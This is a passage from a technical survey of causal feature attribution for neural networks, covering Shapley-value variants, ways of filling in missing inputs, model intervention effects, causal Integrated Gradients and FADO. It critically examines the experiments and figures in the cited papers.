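The assumption also fails when a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, takes each output as its next input. In that case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun the network on every training sequence with the changed value and calculate new means and covariances. They applied this method to a network that predicts a plane's movements. In one landing on a slippery runway, the pilot could not brake in time. The plane's sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seconds strongly affected the network's prediction of its sideways acceleration. This finding agreed with the flight recorder's report. A normal landing did not show the same pattern.

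### A test with known answers

Agreement with an accident report is weak evidence, because many methods could produce a plausible explanation of one flight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested their attributions on artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other. The rest were close to 0 in both classes, so they carried no information about the class. A recurrent network with a single hidden unit learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy.

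The comparison method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. To check both methods, the researchers replaced each of the first three inputs, one at a time, with random values near 0 and counted how many predictions changed across a million sequences.

| Input | Causal attribution | Integrated Gradients | Changed predictions per million | Average test error after replacement |
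|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 | 0.01068 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01059 |

The results for the third input support the causal method, which gave it an attribution of 0, whereas Integrated Gradients gave it 0.2. Replacing this input changed no predictions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the network never used it, but unchanged predictions do not prove that. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and a prediction changes only when this number crosses a threshold, so smaller effects would go unnoticed. The published attributions also show only positive values, so a negative attribution could appear as 0.

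For the other two inputs, the causal attributions are in the wrong order. Replacing the first input changed 217 times as many predictions as replacing the second, but the second has the larger attribution. Integrated Gradients ranks all three inputs correctly by how many predictions changed when each was replaced.

Replacing the second input raised the test error slightly more than replacing the first. The error was 0.01059 with nothing replaced, and it rose by 0.00013 for the second input and 0.00009 for the first. These increases are hard to reconcile with the number of changed predictions. If the error is the share of misclassified sequences, as the accuracy of 98.94% suggests, nine changed predictions in a million could raise it by at most 0.000009.

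The attributions and the counts also measure different things. When one input is replaced in a real sequence, the network can still use the other two informative inputs. Even replacing the first input changed only 0.2% of predictions. The causal attribution starts from a run on the average sequence, in which the other informative inputs are close to 0. The input under study is then the only evidence about the class, so it can have a large effect there and almost none in a real sequence. A better test would have replaced inputs with values typical of the opposite class, and replaced two or three at once.

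### The limits of averaging over the other inputs

In a network that does not feed its outputs back, an input's causal attribution depends only on that input's own value, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider an advantage. By contrast, for a program that multiplies a by b, Integrated Gradients with a reference of a = 2 and b = 2 gives a = 3 an attribution of 3.5 when b is 5 and 51 when b is 100. They call this misleading because a has the same value in both cases.

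But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in one case and 100 in the other. Someone explaining a single prediction would probably want the attribution to reflect that difference. Averaging also hides the influence of both inputs in a program that outputs 1 when the inputs differ.

Researchers use the term "average causal effect" in different ways, so it helps to check the formula in each paper. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) replace some input features with a baseline value and compare the network's output probabilities before and after. They multiply the size of the change by the relative entropy between the two distributions, then average over inputs.

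For example, suppose replacing a feature changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. The usual effect on the first class is a change of 0.4. The relative entropy is 0.74 bits, so the product is 0.29, which is neither a difference in probability nor a number of bits. Diallo and colleagues' measure uses the absolute size of the change, so it is never negative, although they describe it as capturing the direction of an effect.

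### Shapley values

Explaining a single prediction means dividing credit among inputs that act together. The most popular rule for this is the Shapley value, the same average over orders that gave the intrinsic contributions of Z and W. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. Start with no known inputs, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes to v. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

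φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain input i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the conditions that make this rule unique, as the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953:

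- The credits add up to the total.
- Interchangeable inputs get equal credit.
- An input that never changes v gets none.
- If v is the sum of two functions, each input's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning with a method and software package called SHAP. They showed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its inputs. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. One is that an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

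Shapley values can reveal interactions that disappear in an average effect. For example, the program that outputs 1 when the two rain sensors differ has an average output of 0.18, because the sensors differ on 18% of nights. On a night when X reads 1 and W reads 0, setting either sensor to its reading while the other varies at its usual frequencies raises the expected output to 0.5, and setting both raises it to 1. Each sensor adds 0.32 if it is set first and 0.5 if it is set second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.41, the average of the two.

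An exact calculation for n inputs has to consider 2ⁿ sets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above about 20 inputs. Software therefore samples random orders or sets of inputs. Fast, exact methods exist for models built from decision trees.

### How to fill in the missing inputs

A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so calculating v(S) requires values for the inputs outside S. The two common ways of supplying them can give very different explanations:

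- Marginal filling draws the missing inputs from their usual joint distribution, whatever the known inputs are.
- Conditional filling draws them only from cases in which the known inputs have the values being explained.

With marginal filling, v(S) is E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the missing inputs. With conditional filling, v(S) is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two are equal if the inputs are independent.

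Suppose both sensors in the rain program read 1. The output W is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the sensors is 0.5.

| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal filling | Expected output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X only | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| W only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for X** | **0** | **0.16** |
| **Credit for W** | **0.5** | **0.34** |

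With conditional filling, knowing X raises the expected output by 0.32 if X comes first and does not change it if X comes second, so X gets an average credit of 0.16 even though the program never reads it.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model of two features. If the features x₁ and x₂ have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the model gives them weights of β₁ and β₂, then conditional filling gives

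φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

Marginal filling gives only β₁x₁. If the model ignores the first feature (β₁ = 0), conditional filling still assigns it ρβ₂x₁/2. For the rain sensors, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, ρ is 0.64, β₂ is 0.5 and x₁ is 1, which gives the 0.16 in the table.

Some of the confusion about which filling to use comes from the SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional filling, which is hard to calculate because it requires the distribution of the missing inputs for every combination of known inputs. They therefore offered marginal filling as an approximation that assumes the features are independent.

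Janzing and colleagues, in their paper on feature relevance, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. An input's contribution is the effect of fixing it, and the other inputs then keep their usual distribution:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Marginal filling replaces missing inputs without using what the known inputs reveal about them. Conditional filling uses that information, so an input gets credit for the influence of others that tend to accompany it. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop programmers from "improving" SHAP with better approximations of the conditional version.

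Shapley's conditions give no credit to an input that never changes v, but a feature the network doesn't use can still change v and so get credit. With conditional filling, knowing X changes v from 0.5 to 0.82, even though entering a different X does not change the network's output.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and smartphone motion data. Marginal filling came closer to the true contributions than conditional filling did. However, they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore illustrate how far conditional values can be from that definition, but they are not independent evidence for it.

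Rozenfeld offers another argument against conditional filling. For two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that X influences W and that W influences X. In the rain example, X gets 0.32 and W gets 0.18 under the first assumption, while X gets 0 and W gets 0.5 under the second. The averages are 0.16 for X and 0.34 for W. Neither assumption is true, since the weather causes both readings. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional filling treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed.

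Conditional values therefore do not measure effects on the program's output, but they might still be useful. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from whether they had used each of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values and differed from its marginal ones. For an accurate model, then, conditional values show how informative each feature is about the outcome.

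Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version, but says the conditional one is right for finding which features carry information about the prediction.

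### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal filling is that it creates unnatural inputs. Rozenfeld, who favours the method, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Combining one person's age with another's licence can produce a licensed driver under 16. Frye and colleagues show handwritten digits in which some pixels come from one image and the rest from another, so the result is not a digit.

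Training does not control how a network responds to impossible inputs, so two networks could agree on every realistic input and still get different explanations. The average causal effect of Chattopadhyay and colleagues has the same weakness, because it also combines a chosen value of one input with the usual distribution of the others.

Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation should give the most credit to those five features.

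With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling produced far fewer wrong explanations. Marginal filling failed because it combined features from different cases that didn't fit together, so the model treated the mixtures themselves as outliers.

Unnatural inputs can also help conceal discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Marginal filling gave sex a value of zero in the new network, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for both networks.

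This is possible because the other inputs reveal a lot about a person's sex. If the two rain sensors always agreed, a program that read X and one that read W would always give the same output. On a night when both sensors read 1, marginal filling would give all the credit to whichever sensor the program read, while conditional filling would give each sensor 0.25.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a more deliberate deception from earlier research. Attackers built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs but behaved differently for unrealistic ones. Because marginal filling mostly tested the models on unrealistic inputs, it gave the sensitive feature no credit.

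### Replies to the objection

The zero for sex is correct in the sense that changing that entry on the form and leaving the rest alone would not affect the penalised network's prediction. But this won't reassure a regulator who wants to know whether the network treats men and women differently.

Conditional filling does not answer the regulator's question either. It would give sex a nonzero value even in a network that used only a legitimate qualification, if more men than women had it. A nonzero value therefore shows that sex is informative about the predictions, and someone still has to judge whether the inputs responsible for it are acceptable.

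Rozenfeld replies that unnatural inputs are a practical problem caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, while conditional filling rests on a mistaken principle. But the outlier experiment shows that a practical problem can still make an explanation wrong. The reply is more convincing for a simple linear model, which applies the same rule to every combination of inputs, than for a neural network. The deliberate attack is even harder to dismiss as poor extrapolation, because its designers chose how the model would respond to unrealistic inputs.

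Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the paper on feature relevance with Janzing, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fixes the known inputs by intervention, as marginal filling does, but averages only over combinations that fall in a set Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z].

In practice, a separate classifier judges which inputs are realistic. Changing a model's behaviour outside Z then doesn't affect the explanation, which blocks the deliberate attack if the classifier is accurate. *RelShap* (2026) notes that the explanation may depend on the classifier's quality.

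The restriction can also bring back credit for unused inputs. Suppose the classifier rejects nights on which the rain sensors disagree. Fixing X at 1 then leaves only cases where W is also 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. X gets a credit of 0.25, more than the 0.16 from conditional filling. If the classifier accepts every combination that ever occurs, X gets 0 again. The result therefore depends on how rare a combination must be to count as unrealistic.

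Another proposal multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that unlikely inputs have little effect on the explanation. Taufiq and colleagues show that explaining this product can misrepresent the model. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, their joint probability density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2). Multiplying it by the output of a model that computes exp(x₁²/2) leaves a function of x₂ alone. The method then gives x₁ no credit, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

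### Choosing a version for a purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right way to fill in missing features depends on the application. People refused a loan need to know which entries the bank's model responded to. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their marginal or conditional Shapley values, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the formula, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is the change in the output from setting that feature to its average.

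In Chen and colleagues' other example, a biologist wants to find the genes that control the response to a drug, and the model is only a tool. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a type of model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes that the model had left out. An alternative is to keep marginal filling and fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

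Conditional values also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation, it received credit and the other features received less. Similarly, in the rain example, W gets the full 0.5 if the explanation leaves out X. An auditor could use this property to look for indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that the model's designers had excluded. It is a disadvantage for anyone who expects the explanation of a fixed model to stay the same.

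Even after someone has chosen how to fill in omitted inputs, Shapley values depend on how common each input value is. Suppose a program adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. When both are 2, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the second 0.9, although both affect the sum in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the difference makes sense, because the credits explain why the output differs from its average, and the second input is further from its own average.

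Sundararajan and Najmi propose filling in missing inputs from a single reference input instead, which gives the program's two inputs equal credit again if the reference has the same value for both. The credits then depend on the choice of reference. For example, a program might output 1 only when both rain sensors read 1, as they do on the night being explained. If the reference is a night when both read 0, each sensor gets a credit of 0.5. If it is a night when X reads 1 and W reads 0, W gets all the credit.

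Sundararajan and Najmi say that the proof that Shapley values are unique loses its meaning when so many versions are available. The proof applies only after someone has chosen the value function v, and that choice causes most of the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend that every study state which version it calculates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values for feature importance except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Some researchers build a causal graph of the features into the calculation.

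The people who use explanations may have different priorities. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley value and found the clearest was one that draws each missing feature independently, ignoring even the relationships among them. This version creates more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal filling, so an explanation that is easy to follow may depend on how the model responds to inputs that never occur in use.

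## Whether a feature that moves the model also causes the outcome in the world

A model trained for accuracy uses whatever helps it predict the outcome, including features that have no effect on the outcome. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and the number of people swimming, so a model that doesn't receive the temperature can predict drownings from sales.

A useful feature can also be an effect of the outcome. Suppose a program estimates the probability of rain from both sensors. The correct estimate is 0.99 when both read 1, 0.5 when they disagree and 0.01 when both read 0. Changing either reading from 0 to 1 raises the estimate by 0.49 but has no effect on the weather.

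The model's response to a feature can have the opposite sign to the feature's effect in the world. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts body mass index. If the people who eat the most in the training data are fit runners, the network may learn that eating more lowers body mass. It will then make bad predictions for people who eat a lot and don't run.

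### When a response marks a direct cause

Cheng and colleagues ask under what conditions a model's response to a feature does reveal a cause of the real outcome. They define the model intervention effect of a yes-or-no feature Xᵢ as

MIE = P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ = 1, x′) − P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ = 0, x′),

where x′ stands for the values of all the other features and both probabilities come from the model. The average model intervention effect, or AMIE, is the mean of this difference over a dataset. It equals the average causal effect of the input on the model's output, and is 0.49 for each sensor in the rain estimate.

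Two assumptions connect this number to the world:

- **Faithfulness.** The data come from a causal graph, and variables are independent (given any others) exactly when the graph implies that they are.
- **Computational compatibility.** The model gives the true conditional probability of the outcome for every combination of features.

The main theorem also requires that no variables are unobserved and that no feature is an effect of the outcome. According to the theorem, a feature then has a non-zero AMIE if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome.

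A non-zero AMIE does imply a direct cause, because once the direct causes are known, no other feature that precedes the outcome adds information about it. If a model received the number of swimmers and everything else that directly affects drownings, its exact predictions would not depend on ice cream sales. They would not depend on temperature either if temperature affected drownings only through swimming, so the AMIE misses indirect causes. The rain estimate does not meet the conditions because the sensor readings are effects of the rain.

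The converse can fail, because a direct cause whose positive and negative effects cancel has an AMIE of zero. Suppose W is a fair coin, X is 1 with probability 0.9 when W is 1 and 0.3 when W is 0, and Y is 1 exactly when X and W differ. Every pair of these variables is dependent, whether or not we condition on the third, so the data are faithful to a graph in which X and W both cause Y. But changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y half the time and lowers it half the time, so the AMIE of X is zero.

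The theorem is appealing mainly because an analyst has to know only that no feature is an effect of the outcome, not how the features influence one another. Biologists, for example, know that gene activity affects the production of a protein but often don't know which genes affect which others.

### Hidden causes and false positives

Hidden causes can make a model respond to features that have no effect on the outcome. Suppose rain causes road accidents, and the data record whether a lawn is wet and whether its sprinkler was on, but not whether it rained. A model that predicts accidents from these data will respond to the wet lawn as a proxy for rain. It will also respond to the sprinkler, because a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler was on. Switching the sprinkler to "on" in the model's input therefore lowers the predicted risk of an accident, although sprinklers don't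 prevent accidents.

Cheng and colleagues show that such false positives arise in three ways. The feature may cause a proxy, as the sprinkler does, or share a hidden common cause with one. Both kinds can be detected by testing whether the feature alone is independent of the outcome. The sprinkler, for example, is on equally often on days with and without accidents. In the third case, a chain of hidden common causes and intermediate features connects the feature to the outcome, and this test does not detect the false positive.

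They do not count the lawn as a false positive, because they accept a proxy for the hidden cause. That is reasonable for finding out what kind of information a model uses, but watering a lawn doesn't cause accidents. By the same rule, if temperature directly affected drownings and was missing from the data, ice cream sales would count as a correct finding, which is the mistake the ice cream example is meant to illustrate.

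### Tests on simulated and semi-synthetic data

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems on random causal graphs of 40 to 80 variables, training logistic regressions and random forests (collections of decision trees) on 10,000 cases from each. They report the agreement between the true direct causes and the features with non-zero AMIEs:

| Hidden variables | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
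| Two to six, all with an observed cause or proxy | 84–99% |
| Two to six direct causes with no observed cause or proxy | 69–86% |

The printed formula for agreement could never give less than 100%, so the figures are probably the share of true causes found. If so, a method that selected every feature would score perfectly, and the figures would give little evidence about false positives.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the last row's situation rules out a causal interpretation. But a hidden cause unrelated to every feature acts like ordinary noise, which doesn't invalidate the theorem's reasoning. The noise does make the true probabilities harder to learn, and the models' accuracy fell to as low as 63%.

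A semi-synthetic test used Insurance, an existing probabilistic model of car insurance with known causes. The outcome was the cost of a claim for the customer's own car, whose direct causes are the damage, the car's value and theft. After the variables were converted to 80 yes-or-no features, a logistic regression and a random forest trained on them were both 98.6% accurate.

For the logistic regression, the six features with the largest AMIEs all described direct causes, and the next four did not. The top ten by the model's own coefficients and the top ten by a Shapley-based measure each contained four features that described direct causes. For the forest, a severe accident, which is not a direct cause, had a larger AMIE (0.17) than theft (0.13).

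Two models with the same accuracy gave different answers, so high accuracy does not establish that a model matches the true probabilities. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who know the direct causes could use the AMIE to choose the more trustworthy model. This use is sensible, but it checks a model against existing knowledge instead of discovering causes. The yes-or-no coding is another problem, because setting "severe damage" to 1 while "no damage" is also 1 describes a car that cannot exist.

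In a second semi-synthetic test, on a network called Water, the models were less accurate and the rankings contained fewer direct causes.

### Building known causes into the network

The AMIE holds the other features fixed, so it leaves out any effect that one feature has through another. In an example from *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, a person's socioeconomic status affects their education and job, and all three affect income. An ordinary network that predicts income has no connections between these inputs.

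The paper's solution adds connections between inputs wherever the known causal graph has an arrow. Training alternates between the ordinary part of the network and the whole network, with a penalty when the new connections reproduce the input values poorly. The method needs at least part of the graph and assumes no hidden common causes.

On artificial data with three features, the average error in the estimated total effects was 0.06 with the added connections and 0.08 without them. On measurements of proteins in cells, it was 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the best existing method. For data on cars' fuel economy, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5, so that result is weak evidence about true causes. The effects describe how the new network responds when its inputs influence one another, and they can't explain an ordinary, already trained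 network.

Kancheti and colleagues instead have the user specify the shape of an effect, such as zero, steadily rising or U-shaped, and penalise the network during training for departing from it. An ordinary network that classified cars by fuel economy had learned nearly the opposite of the expected effect of engine size, with a correlation of −0.945 between the learned and expected curves. The new training raised the correlation to 0.977, while accuracy fell from 88.05% to 87.34%. This makes the model's behaviour match the user's beliefs about the world, but does not test whether those beliefs are true.

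### Causal Shapley values

Shapley values can also take account of influences between features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

which looks the same as the one Janzing and colleagues used to justify marginal filling. Here, however, the intervention changes the features in the world instead of the values entered into the program, so the features they influence change too.

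For example, suppose a program again outputs W, but its other input is either the weather Z or the sensor X. All the inputs are 1, so the credit to divide is 0.5.

| Version | Inputs Z and W | Inputs X and W |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Z 0, W 0.5 | X 0, W 0.5 |
| Conditional | Z 0.2, W 0.3 | X 0.16, W 0.34 |
| Causal | Z 0.2, W 0.3 | X 0, W 0.5 |

Rain affects the reading of W, so setting Z to 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Z gets credit for this even though the program never reads it. Setting X to 1 doesn't affect W, so X gets no credit. Causal values can therefore distinguish an influence from a common cause, which neither of the other versions can do from the same data.

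Another version considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives Z 0.4 and W 0.1. This suits people who want to trace an output to its root cause, but adding an arrow to the causal graph can change the credits even when the arrow makes no difference. Heskes and colleagues show this with a program that outputs 1 when two independent fair coins differ. Assuming that one coin comes first changes the credits from 0.25 each to 0 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second.

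An analyst can use the method without a complete causal graph, but has to put the features into ordered groups and say for each group whether its members influence one another or only share a hidden cause.

Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals, which is low for October and high for December. The marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, and so distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. There is no correct attribution to check these results against, and the researchers say that user studies are still needed.

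Causal Shapley values show how a model's prediction would respond to changes in the world, not how the real outcome would respond. In the program that estimates the probability of rain, each sensor gets a credit of 0.24 when both read 1, because wetting a sensor would change the estimate, though not whether it rains. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a similar problem with a feature that helps prediction only by correcting for noise in another feature, as the sprinkler does for the wet lawn. In its example, causal Shapley values wrongly gave such a feature negative relevance.

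### Replacing the prediction with the outcome

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, address the real outcome directly. Their do-Shapley values use

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)],

where Y is the outcome itself. They prove that no other measure satisfies their chosen conditions for dividing credit among causes. In one of their examples, a loyal customer is expected to leave a video streaming service, and the company wants to know how much its discounts, advertising and sales calls each contributed.

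For rain and the two sensors, v(S) is 0.5 for every set of readings, because changing a sensor's reading doesn't affect the weather, so each sensor's do-Shapley value is zero. As *Null importance* points out, the meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on the value function. Here it means that the sensors don't contribute to rain, although the program depends on both.

Calculating v(S) requires knowing how the outcome arises in the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph and data in which every combination of values can occur. The graph may include hidden common causes, as long as the graph and data still determine every v(S).

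*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that if a graph and observational data determine the effect of setting each variable alone, they also determine the effect of setting any group of variables together, so there is no need to check every set. Saengkyongam and Silva showed that joint effects cannot, in general, be inferred from experiments on single variables, and the new result doesn't change that.

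The calculation can also skip many sets of variables. If A affects Y only through B, setting both variables has the same effect as setting B alone. For d variables, the number of sets that need separate calculations ranges from d to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph.

### Passing credit back along a causal graph

Shapley methods become too slow when there are thousands of features, as in studies of gene activity. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, adapt Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a reference input to the actual one. Their method works as follows:

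1. Fit an equation that predicts each feature from its direct causes in a known graph.
2. Split each feature's change along the path into the part its causes predict and a remainder.
3. Credit the predicted part to the causes and the remainder to the feature itself.

Suppose a model outputs B, and B equals 2A plus other influences. If A rises from 0 to 2 and B rises from 0 to 5, A gets 4 units of credit and B gets the other 1. The basic version of the method passes credit back along only one arrow in the causal graph, and an extended version passes it back along two.

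The method needs a graph with no loops. A hidden common cause biases the results, because its influence ends up in the remainder, which the method counts as the feature's own effect.

Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with up to 1,000 features. For features that have no causes among the other features, its ranking almost perfectly matched the ranking by true effect on the model's prediction. It did slightly better than causal Shapley values and took much less time. Michiels and colleagues call the method "true to the data" rather than to the model, but this test measured how the model would respond to changes in the world.

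They next simulated cells whose development depends on a known set of regulatory genes, and tested how well the method ranked these genes above others. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking 100, it scored 97.8. They then deliberately corrupted the graph among the regulatory genes:

| Error in the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
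| Arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing arrows did the most damage. False arrows did little damage, probably because they had almost no weight in the fitted equations. This suggests that an analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists should include it, but should be careful about its direction. Errors among genes not involved in development had little effect.

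The last test used real immune cells, some of which researchers had exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein. A network learned to identify the exposed cells. Causal Integrated Gradients ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon higher than the two comparison methods did. Those two methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. In B cells, for example, such genes made up 77% of the top 250 from DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, and 56% of the top 250 from the causal method.

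Some of the advantage for regulatory genes comes from the method itself, which moves credit from genes to their regulators. However, in the simulated cells, the method also picked out different regulators for different stages of development, which a fixed graph alone could not explain. The network predicted whether a cell had been exposed, and none of the genes caused that, because the experimenters chose which cells to expose. The credits in this test may still help to identify which genes start the cell's response to exposure.

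### Dividing credit among actions

Someone deciding what to do needs to know how actions affect the real outcome. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, define a Causal Attribution Score for a chosen set of actions, each with a baseline and a target level. They use the Shapley rule to divide the actions' joint effect on a person with given characteristics among the actions, then convert the absolute value of each action's credit into a share of the sum of absolute values. Credits of 8 and −2 become shares of 80% and 20%, and a separate score keeps the signs.

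An action's share of the effect across a whole population can be scored in two ways. One averages the action's share of each person's effect, and the other adds up the effects before calculating the share. Suppose one action contributes all of one person's effect of 1, and another contributes all of a second person's effect of 99. The first method gives each action 50%, while the second gives them 1% and 99%. Shares also don't show whether the actions have a sizeable effect, so Georgiades and Varnava advise keeping the original effects when choosing an action.

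The score requires the usual conditions for a clean experiment, or measurements of everything that affects both the actions and the outcome. In simulations with three interacting actions, the average error in the shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when each action's effect was estimated separately. This advantage grew as the interactions got stronger and disappeared when there were none.

A related score, Feature-CAS, attributes differences between people in a treatment's estimated effect to their features. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed but second for predicting the bonus's effect. The ranking does not mean changing the number of dependants would change the effect. It may also be unstable, because the estimated effect for a typical person averaged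 −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

### Predicting effects from a table of data

FADO dispenses with both the causal graph and the model to explain. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network on simulated tables of data for which they knew the effect of every feature. Given a new table, the network estimates each feature's effect on the outcome:

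τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y).

Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so this compares a high value with a low one.

The causal assumptions remain in the choice of simulations. If several causal models fit a table equally well, the ideal estimate is an average of their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. For instance, records of sensor X and the original rain program's output fit both a model in which X has no effect and one in which its effect is 0.64. If the two models were equally common in training, the estimate before rescaling would be 0.32, which is wrong under both models.

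On new simulated tables, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, against 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. FADO's correlation was lowest for linear data with bell-shaped noise and for data with hidden confounders, where the data often don't determine the effects. On linear data with other kinds of noise, a method designed for such data did slightly better than FADO. FADO also beat do-Shapley values on three of five kinds of data, even though the do-Shapley calculation used the true causal model. That comparison favours FADO, because do-Shapley values divide credit among features and are not meant to equal τ.

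Flaxman and colleagues also added misleading columns to real data with simulated outcomes. FADO gave almost no effect to columns of noise, but it gave average effects of 0.18 to 0.53 to columns that were merely correlated with a true cause, where ordinary regression gave less than 0.02. For columns calculated from the outcome, its estimates ranged from 0.35 to 1.12, which was better than regression but far from the correct value of zero. These results don't support the paper's statement that FADO reliably gives proxies an effect of zero.

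FADO did worse on a real marketing experiment in which a company randomly chose which customers received an email and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a noisy copy of the outcome to the data. FADO gave this copy an effect of 1.03 and the email an effect of −0.01, although the email did affect visits in the experiment.

On 124 real randomised trials without misleading columns, FADO's estimates of the treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results. CausalPFN, a similar network designed to estimate the effect of a single treatment, reached 0.96. Neither figure shows that a network can overcome confounding, because in a randomised trial the simple difference between the two groups already estimates the effect.

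## The effect of concepts and circumstances on language models and agents

People who use a language model often want to know how it responds to a concept, such as the tone of a request, a job applicant's gender or whether a described situation is real. Unlike a sensor reading, which has its own input, a concept is spread over many words. To change it, someone has to write or generate a new version of the text, which can unintentionally change other things too. Researchers can also try to change the concept by changing the network's activations.

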